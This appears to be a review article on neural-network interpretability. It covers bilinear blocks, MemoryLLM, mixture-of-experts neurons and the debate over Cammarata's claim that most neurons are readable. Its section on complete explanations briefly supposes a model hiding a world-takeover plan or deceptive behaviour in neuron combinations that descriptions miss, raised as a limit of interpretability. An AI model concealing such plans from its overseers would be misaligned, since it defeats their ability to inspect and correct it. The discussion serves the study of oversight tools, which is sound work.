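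They also trained a weight-sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. Both results are preliminary, and the researchers picked the signals by hand.

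### Dropping the nonlinearity

A *bilinear* block keeps all its connections but makes their combined effect easier to calculate. It is a gated block without the SiLU function, so a neuron's activation is simply

$$a_i = (w_{\text{gate},i}\cdot x)(w_{\text{up},i}\cdot x).$$

Suppose we want to know how much the block writes along some direction *u*, such as the unembedding vector for "good". Adding up the neurons gives

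$$u\cdot\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i (u\cdot w_{\text{out},i})(w_{\text{gate},i}\cdot x)(w_{\text{up},i}\cdot x) = x^\top Q\,x,$$

$$Q = \tfrac12\sum_i (u\cdot w_{\text{out},i})\left(w_{\text{gate},i}\,w_{\text{up},i}^\top + w_{\text{up},i}\,w_{\text{gate},i}^\top\right).$$

The matrix *Q* depends only on the weights, and its entries give the effect of each pair of input coordinates on the output. Because *Q* is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors $q_k$ of length 1 with real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, and

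$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(q_k\cdot x)^2.$$

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) used this formula to study blocks without running them on text. The formula describes a block exactly, unlike a transcoder, which approximates it, and it doesn't require the neurons to be monosemantic.

Suppose the first coordinate of the stream is 1 after "not" and the second is 1 for "bad". If a neuron multiplies them and writes the product along the direction for "good", then *Q* has eigenvalues of 1/2 and −1/2, with eigenvectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

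| Stream | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" only, (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| "bad" only, (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Both, (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Pearce and colleagues found a similar circuit in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. The circuit promotes positive words when a negation occurs with negative sentiment. Its matrix has a large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and a large negative one (−0.66). These two terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the activation of the corresponding SAE feature.

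The researchers had picked this circuit as a clear example, but two terms also worked well for most features in models of up to 335 million parameters. The correlation was usually above 0.75 on tokens where the feature was active, but this depends on the SAE. In one test, training the SAE 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59.

The method needs an SAE because, in deep models, researchers can't identify which output directions matter from the unembedding vectors alone. The eigenvectors may also be hard to interpret, since they have to be perpendicular and the model's features may not be.

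Bilinear blocks perform slightly worse than SwiGLU blocks. In a six-layer model, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear blocks and 1.321 with SwiGLU after training on the same amount of text. After the same training time, the losses differed by 0.001.

Researchers can also convert an existing model. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinearity from TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, while finetuning it on 400 million tokens. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy they finetuned without the change. Converting a model takes far less compute than training a new one, but finetuning may change how the model computes its answers, so an explanation of the converted model might not be true of the original.

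### Giving the block only the current token

In all these designs, the feedforward block still reads a stream that mixes the outputs of earlier components. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, removed this mixing from the block's input. Their model, developed at Apple, gives every feedforward block the token's original embedding $x_0$ instead of the current stream:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{Attn}_l(x_l) + \text{FFN}_l(x_0).$$

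Each block normalises the embedding separately. A block's output at "bank" is now the same in every sentence, so only attention can distinguish a riverbank from a lender.

The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so researchers can compute every possible output of the blocks and store the results in a table. For a 24-layer model with about 1.2 billion parameters, the table is 12.6 gigabytes. They can also list a neuron's activation for every token, so they won't miss rare cases. A neuron could still respond to unrelated tokens, so this design doesn't rule out polysemanticity. But tokens with similar activation patterns did form recognisable groups, such as punctuation marks, personal names and places.

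Performance drops considerably. The table shows perplexity on web text after training on 50 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Total parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 265 million | 23.19 |
| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 22.08 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208 million | 20.93 |
| Ordinary | 737 million | 19.73 |

At the same size, MemoryLLM's perplexity was 12% higher than the ordinary model's, and it still did worse with 64% more parameters. MemoryLLM looks better if one leaves out the parameters that the table replaces, and this smaller count matters for running it on limited hardware.

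A compromise called Flex-MemoryLLM moves up to three eighths of each block's parameters into a linear map that takes the residual stream as input. It performed nearly as well as an ordinary model of the same total size, but part of each block again depends on the stream's mixed information. *TIDE* (2026) describes a related design that adds the token's identity to the stream at every layer. This keeps the identity available to later blocks but doesn't separate it from the other information in the stream.

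Jaiswal and colleagues also used MemoryLLM to study what feedforward blocks are for. Halving the blocks' contribution lowered accuracy by 39% on a set of school science questions, which they class as a recall test, but by only 3% on questions about everyday physical reasoning. They concluded that the blocks matter more for recall than for reasoning. The choice of tests may explain some of the difference. On Winogrande, a reasoning test with two possible answers, the model's original accuracy was only 52%, so it could not fall much before reaching the 50% expected from guessing.

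This conclusion probably doesn't apply to ordinary models. A MemoryLLM neuron receives no information from attention, so it can't combine an athlete's first name and surname, as the early blocks of ordinary models seem to do. Removing a single block also hurt MemoryLLM mainly when the block was in the first few layers, while the ordinary model depended most on the blocks near both ends.

### Sending tokens to different experts

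Many of the largest current models already use a mixture-of-experts design, which might make their neurons easier to read. Features in different experts can't interfere unless the router selects both experts for the same token.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea in a version of the toy model of superposition. They used 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, and either kept the dimensions in one network or divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, each dimension represented fewer features. They call this greater monosemanticity, but they measured superposition and didn't check whether features lined up with neurons. The undivided network reconstructed the features better, though its advantage shrank as the number of experts grew.

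*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested neurons in 12 language models. It trained sparse probes for 58 concepts, including parts of speech and types of code, and recorded the best result in each model. Single neurons often detected a concept almost perfectly in mixture-of-experts models but did much worse in ordinary (dense) ones. Total size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, beat the dense 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Models that used a smaller share of their experts per token also had cleaner neurons, although these models differ in other ways too.

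The comparison favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues searched every expert in every layer, which gave these models more chances to produce a good probe. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If a neuron would respond to both French and computer code, but the router never sends code to its expert, the neuron would look like a French detector. It would also work as one in practice, so the gain is real, but it comes partly from the router.

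The router may itself be hard to interpret. *RouterInterp* (2026) points out that a routing decision can be polysemantic even if every expert is monosemantic. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) proposes a router that favours experts with more interpretable activations.

Herbst and colleagues also had a language model describe whole experts, and most descriptions were accurate enough to distinguish an expert's texts from those of other experts in its layer. Many experts had narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting system.

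Findings about mixture-of-experts models apply directly to many models in use, unlike findings about the other designs. But these findings are also a reason not to assume that the same holds for dense models such as Llama 3.1 8B, where every neuron processes every token.

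## Can most neurons in current models be read after all?

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image model Google introduced in 2014. The neuron fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) presented it as one that mixes unrelated things. They wanted to study networks one neuron and one connection at a time, and neurons like this made that harder.

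Nick Cammarata, one of those researchers, has now changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that the neuron detects V shapes and that most neurons in current language models are readable too. He published the essay on 15 October at Goodfire, an AI startup, and calls it a working hypothesis.

### What a cat has in common with a car

One neuron reacts to cat faces and to the fronts of cars seen at an angle, both of which narrow to a point. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI...*, it also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

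These extra cases are the best evidence for the new description. If the neuron had one job for cats and an unrelated one for cars, we would have no reason to expect it to respond to a pool table. The dobermann matters too, since a neuron for animal faces should respond to it.

"V shape" may not fully describe what the neuron detects. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. The description would be incomplete if a cat's face excited the neuron more than an equally sharp V on a road sign.

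Cammarata found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, according to a passage quoted by the newsletter thezvi. When he gets stuck on a neuron, he tries to describe it without using a group of nouns such as "cats and cars", which hides what the pictures have in common.

He also withdraws the circuit that introduced superposition in *Zoom In*, where a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had assumed that the network stored the car feature in a combination of these neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

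### Two reasons for sharing a neuron

Cammarata presents superposition as a second principle of learning, which takes over when a network no longer has enough neurons to group only related things. The network could then combine unrelated things in many almost equally good ways, so knowing which things share a neuron would tell a researcher almost nothing.

His alternative is *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". These meanings are connected because "diy" contains "iy" and stands for "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the fully trained neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings, since "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

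Another neuron, in a frontier language model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr". Base64 turns "pro" into "cHJv", for example, so people who can't read the code wouldn't see the connection. The Bengali text turned out to be related to "pr" as well.

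Cammarata allows for causes of confusing neurons other than recursive generalisation. Poor tools or poor explanations can make a readable neuron look confusing, and a badly designed network can learn confusing neurons. He thinks these problems and recursive generalisation together account for most of what researchers had blamed on superposition.

His case for studying neurons directly goes as follows:

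1. Networks use one learning principle, or come close enough that exceptions don't get in the way.
2. With modern models and tools, studying their neurons goes much better than most people expect.
3. Each neuron that researchers understand makes its neighbours easier to understand, so the work speeds up.
4. This might be most of what interpretability needs. Cammarata calls this step highly speculative.

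Someone can accept that most neurons are readable and still reject the last step, which is roughly what several of his critics do.

### Retraining the image model

In the original InceptionV1, Cammarata and his colleagues found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He now blames architectural problems that overloaded the later layers. Since 2014, researchers have changed how they build deep networks to help the later layers learn. After he made such changes and retrained the model with the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

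This is strong evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't cause the problem, because the new network had no more neurons than the original yet didn't have the old mixtures. It is less informative about the original network's neurons, since a different architecture may have learned different ones. Cammarata therefore retrained the original architecture, which again produced messy late layers, and followed the least readable neurons he could find through training. These were growing into reasonable neighbouring concepts.

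He then trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one that responded to many kinds of car. Larger versions had several neurons in its place, each responding to a more specific kind. He found no size at which neurons began to combine unrelated things.

The toy models of superposition could partly explain this too. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, narrow networks left many features unrepresented instead of fitting them all in. A small image model might have readable neurons because it does not represent the features it has no room for. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether the broad car neuron in a small model still helps with rare kinds of car.

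SAEs have split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into features that look more monosemantic. This doesn't settle the question either, because an SAE could divide a mixture of cats and cars into its two parts, but it could also divide a V-shape detector into "V-shaped cats" and "V-shaped cars" through feature splitting.

### What the 90% figure counts

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

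As thezvi points out, the 90% isn't comparable to the 1.7% of neurons that OpenAI's 2023 project found interpretable by its most generous measure, though many reports compared them. The two figures come from different models and count different things.

| Study | Model | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated explanations, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
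| Cammarata's new audit of the same model | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Cammarata's preliminary audits | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

The 2023 project scored each neuron by how well GPT-4 could predict its activations from a short description, so a neuron with one clear function could still score poorly. The new audits instead test whether a neuron has one main function.

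Counting poles rather than neurons also raises the figure. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at both poles. Even those neurons have two jobs if their poles do different things. Describing the poles separately is reasonable, but a reader who takes "pole" to mean "neuron" will overestimate how many neurons have one main job.

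The audit of GPT-2 XL, which Hindustan Times reports, is more useful because it keeps the model fixed. The model's neurons have hardly any negative pole, since their activation function never falls below about −0.17, so counting poles would make little difference. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points, so sampling chance can't explain the increase from 1.7% to 70% either. The increase must come from better tools, a different standard or both.

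Researchers could apply the 2023 scoring method to the new descriptions to see whether the results differ because of the tools or the standard. If most of the 350 or so neurons scored well, that would mean the old tools were the problem, while poor scores would mean that "one main meaning" is a much easier test to pass than the 2023 one.

Cammarata says the percentages depend on choices such as whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing and how far to look into the weaker activations. In smaller sets of neurons that he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. He didn't think a single score was very important, but included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

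### Finding a neuron's modes

Tigges and colleagues published the essay's technical companion on 10 November. They work at Goodfire and Cammarata is a co-author, so the study is more careful than the essay but not independent of it. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and tried to establish what its neurons do instead of counting how many look interpretable.

For each neuron, the researchers traced the earlier neurons that drove its strong activations and the later neurons that used its output. They then grouped activations with similar connections into *modes*, each of which is one way the model uses the neuron. Activations on two texts about different topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both.

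For the neuron that promotes "John" in texts about both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, the texts would probably form one mode if similar earlier neurons activate it and the same later neurons use its output in both cases. They might form two modes if one set of neurons activates it for software and another for the Bible, even though the output is the same.

Most neurons had either one mode or one far more important than the rest. Neurons with several important modes had few enough to describe. Tigges and colleagues still call some neurons genuinely polysemantic. They also describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "Tornado". Both words end in "ado", which might be how the second mode began, but their meanings differ.

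The study also compares the number of modes against a baseline of random directions, each of which mixes the activations of many neurons. If neurons are natural units, random directions should have more modes and be harder to describe. Similar results for both would suggest that the method finds a few neat roles in almost anything. This is a real risk, since annotators in the BERT study found patterns in random directions as often as in the model's own units.

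### What the descriptions can predict

An AI agent wrote a description of each neuron after running experiments on it. One neuron, for instance, fires on the percent sign after "1" in text about the wealth of "the 1%", and feeds into neurons related to social class. Tigges and colleagues then tested whether such descriptions could predict what the neurons would do.

In the first test, a judge model read a description and decided whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This shows the descriptions capture a good deal, but random text is an easy comparison. A passage about the wealth of "the 1%" is easier to tell apart from a recipe than from a passage about a 1% rise in prices.

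Even with 95% accuracy, most of the passages that fit the neuron's description may be ones in which it doesn't fire. Suppose it fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95% of both the firing and the non-firing ones. The judge would pick 95 passages in which the neuron fires and 4,995 in which it doesn't, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be right. Someone searching a large collection of text for a rare behaviour would need much higher accuracy.

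In the second, more demanding test, the researchers ablated a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, then substituted activations that a model had simulated from the description, one token at a time. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the reversible damage.

The 73% is a share of what a perfect simulation of this kind could recover, which may be less than the total loss increase from ablation. If ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and a perfect simulation could undo 0.08 of that, the description would recover about 0.058, or 58% of the total. This is still better evidence than a good correlation, because the simulated activations have to be accurate where the model uses them. A description that fits only tokens with little influence on the output would recover almost nothing.

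In a third test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens had. This confirms that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons. But if a description mentions only Colorado, the model will write about Colorado, so the test can't reveal a second role that the description leaves out.

### Does "one main job" mean one thing?

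Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay's standard for saying a neuron has a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

The "iy" neuron shows why people disagree about this. It responds to a pair of letters and to a phrase that doesn't contain them. If "monosemantic" means that one description covers everything a neuron responds to, this neuron isn't monosemantic, and knowing how it acquired its second meaning doesn't change that.

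Cammarata replies that why meanings share a neuron matters more than how many there are. He would view a neuron's two or three meanings as related, grouped in one neuron because the network treats them as similar. This is persuasive as advice for studying neurons, but weaker as a defence of the 90% figure, because it changes the question from how many meanings a neuron has to whether they are related.

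A related worry is that a broad enough description could fit any set of inputs. For example, "formal rules" fits both chess openings and French tax law. Researchers can test such a description by checking whether the neuron also fires on other inputs the description covers. If the neuron does not fire on cricket regulations or Latin grammar, "formal rules" is the wrong description. The invented figures below show the same test for a neuron that fires on 200 of 10,000 images.

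| Description | Images that fit it | Of these, images on which the neuron fires | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat faces and car fronts | 400 | 160 | 40% | 80% |
| V shapes | 250 | 190 | 76% | 95% |
| Things with edges | 8,000 | 200 | 2.5% | 100% |

The description "things with edges" covers every case but predicts almost nothing. "V shapes" covers more cases than the list of nouns and predicts better, so it would be a real discovery rather than just a vaguer label.

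Precision and recall don't fully settle the dispute, though, because a description may contain the word "or". "Colorado, or occasionally Tornado" could predict a neuron's activations very well. Tigges and colleagues' accuracy figures are therefore evidence that people can describe neurons concisely, but not that each neuron has one meaning.

### How much do weak activations matter?

Most neurons look cleaner if one considers only their strong activations. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that responds more weakly to related things, such as MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. A *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated because his tool looked only at the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat".

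These weak activations are related to the neuron's main function, but the toy models show that they don't have to be. A network could recover an unrelated feature by adding up weak activations from many neurons, since ten activations of 1 can have the same effect as one activation of 10.

Tigges and colleagues tested this possibility quite directly by removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in each pass, across all the neurons at once. If the model relied heavily on features spread over many weak activations, this should have badly damaged its predictions, but the loss rose by only 2.9%. At that rate, a loss of 2 would rise to about 2.06, increasing perplexity by about 6%.

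They conclude that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or, at the negative pole, below the 3rd. The stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the better a description predicts it. This makes the objection about weak activations much less serious, at least for ordinary text.

Average loss barely reflects damage to rare behaviour, which might be what a safety researcher cares about. Suppose weak activations are essential for one token in 10,000, and removing them raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss would rise by only 0.0005, less than a hundredth of the increase in the example above.

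A gated neuron's activation is usually small when its gate and up values are both negative. Tigges and colleagues discuss using these double-negative activations to restore reasoning in the sparsified model. This suggests that some small activations matter more than their size implies, and that average loss didn't capture all the damage from sparsification.

### Readable neurons and a complete explanation

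Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. He argues that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that their understanding is complete. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks.

The example is deliberately absurd, but it illustrates a real problem. "Pointed objects" could correctly describe the neuron and "socks" the other representation, and neither description would include the plan. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Descriptions of individual neurons don't establish which of these combinations have a special effect.

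Cammarata answers that the neurons constrain one another. As researchers explain more neurons, each new explanation has to fit those around it, so they should become less likely to miss a hidden role. He also suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than finding a concept such as deception among neurons nobody has studied, because the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that researchers won't know to look for in advance.

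Tigges and colleagues' method partly answers the objection, because modes are based on connections as well as the activating text. If the pointed-object neuron regularly had a separate use alongside socks, that use could show up as another mode. However, it would have to occur in the texts they ran, and a plan that the model carried out only in unusual circumstances might not appear in them.

Explaining the connections is also a much larger job than labelling the neurons, although readable neurons do make a circuit easier to work on. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for their grammar circuits, but about 100,000 connections even for a less faithful version.

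### A divided reception

Some of the loudest praise came from OpenAI, where one employee, who posts as roon, thought the work might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Evžen Wybitul, in a post quoted by thezvi, wrote that they were calling it "fine" and gave Leo Gao, first author of the OpenAI study of weight-sparse models, as an example. This second-hand summary of Gao's opinion doesn't include his reasons.

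OpenAI may also have had a business interest. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, an article in The Information, reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Employees who praised the essay may not have known about the talks, but their praise still doesn't help much in judging the evidence.

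Thezvi considers the work an important update about how language models form and operate, but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved.

### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

The essay could be reconciled with earlier research if superposition happens in some parts of the network but not others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not among feedforward neurons. She limits the claim to well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, since compression is unnecessary in a network with room to spare.

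The stream needs compression more than the neurons do, because it has fewer dimensions than a single layer has neurons and carries the output of every layer. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the extra machinery needed to correct the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. On this view, neurons may help remove noise from the signals they read from the stream.

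She also points to the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, which found fewer active pieces than neurons in the feedforward blocks. We would expect more pieces if the blocks computed many more features than they had neurons. This evidence is suggestive, but the model was small, and it predicted text less well when run with only the important pieces. Rare computations that the decomposition failed to find could explain some of that drop.

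This view has the most difficulty explaining Gurnee and colleagues' "social security" neurons, which could identify the compound word only in combination. Cammarata could answer that a probe combined them, and that the researchers didn't show later neurons in the model combining them too. He could also look for a hidden link between the seemingly unrelated phrases that activated each neuron, as he did with "pr".

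### Observations that would separate the explanations

Recursive generalisation and superposition can produce neurons that look identical at the end of training. The two explanations predict different things about how those neurons developed and what happens when researchers train the network again.

| Experiment | If neurons generalise recursively | If unrelated features share neurons |
|---|---|---|
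| Follow a neuron through training | New meanings grow out of earlier ones | A new meaning can appear without any link to the old ones |
| Train smaller networks | Neurons cover broader concepts | Neurons combine more unrelated concepts |
| Train again from different random weights | Similar groups of meanings tend to recur | Many of the groups change |

Cammarata has evidence from the first two experiments, mainly in image models. Following neurons through training is especially useful because it makes it harder to invent a link between concepts afterwards, when almost any two can be found to have something in common. If "do it yourself" appears only after "diy", and "diy" only after "iy", the order supports the proposed link. Predicting the next offshoot before it appeared would be even stronger evidence.

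Knowing which later neurons use a neuron's output gives only limited evidence of what that neuron represents. Suppose a cat detector adds the activations of a V-shape neuron and a fur neuron, and fires when the total exceeds 1.5. If both activations are 1 for a cat, the detector fires. A detector that combined a "cat or car" neuron with a "cat or teapot" neuron would do the same sum. We could distinguish the two circuits only by checking how their neurons respond to other pictures, such as one of a pool table.

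Retraining language models from new random weights could provide the clearest test. If a network pairs 1,000 unrelated concepts at random, a particular pair has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of recurring, so even a 10% recurrence rate would be hard to attribute to chance. But in the toy models, features that never occur together are more likely to share a neuron, so some unrelated pairs should recur more often than chance predicts. Researchers would therefore have to compare related and unrelated pairs that occur together equally rarely.

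The existing evidence on retraining doesn't clearly favour Cammarata. Gurnee and colleagues found that 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium were universal, and one might expect more if neurons follow the natural structure of language. But their test looked for single matching neurons, and separately trained copies may divide the same concepts differently. Comparing groups of meanings would allow for this.
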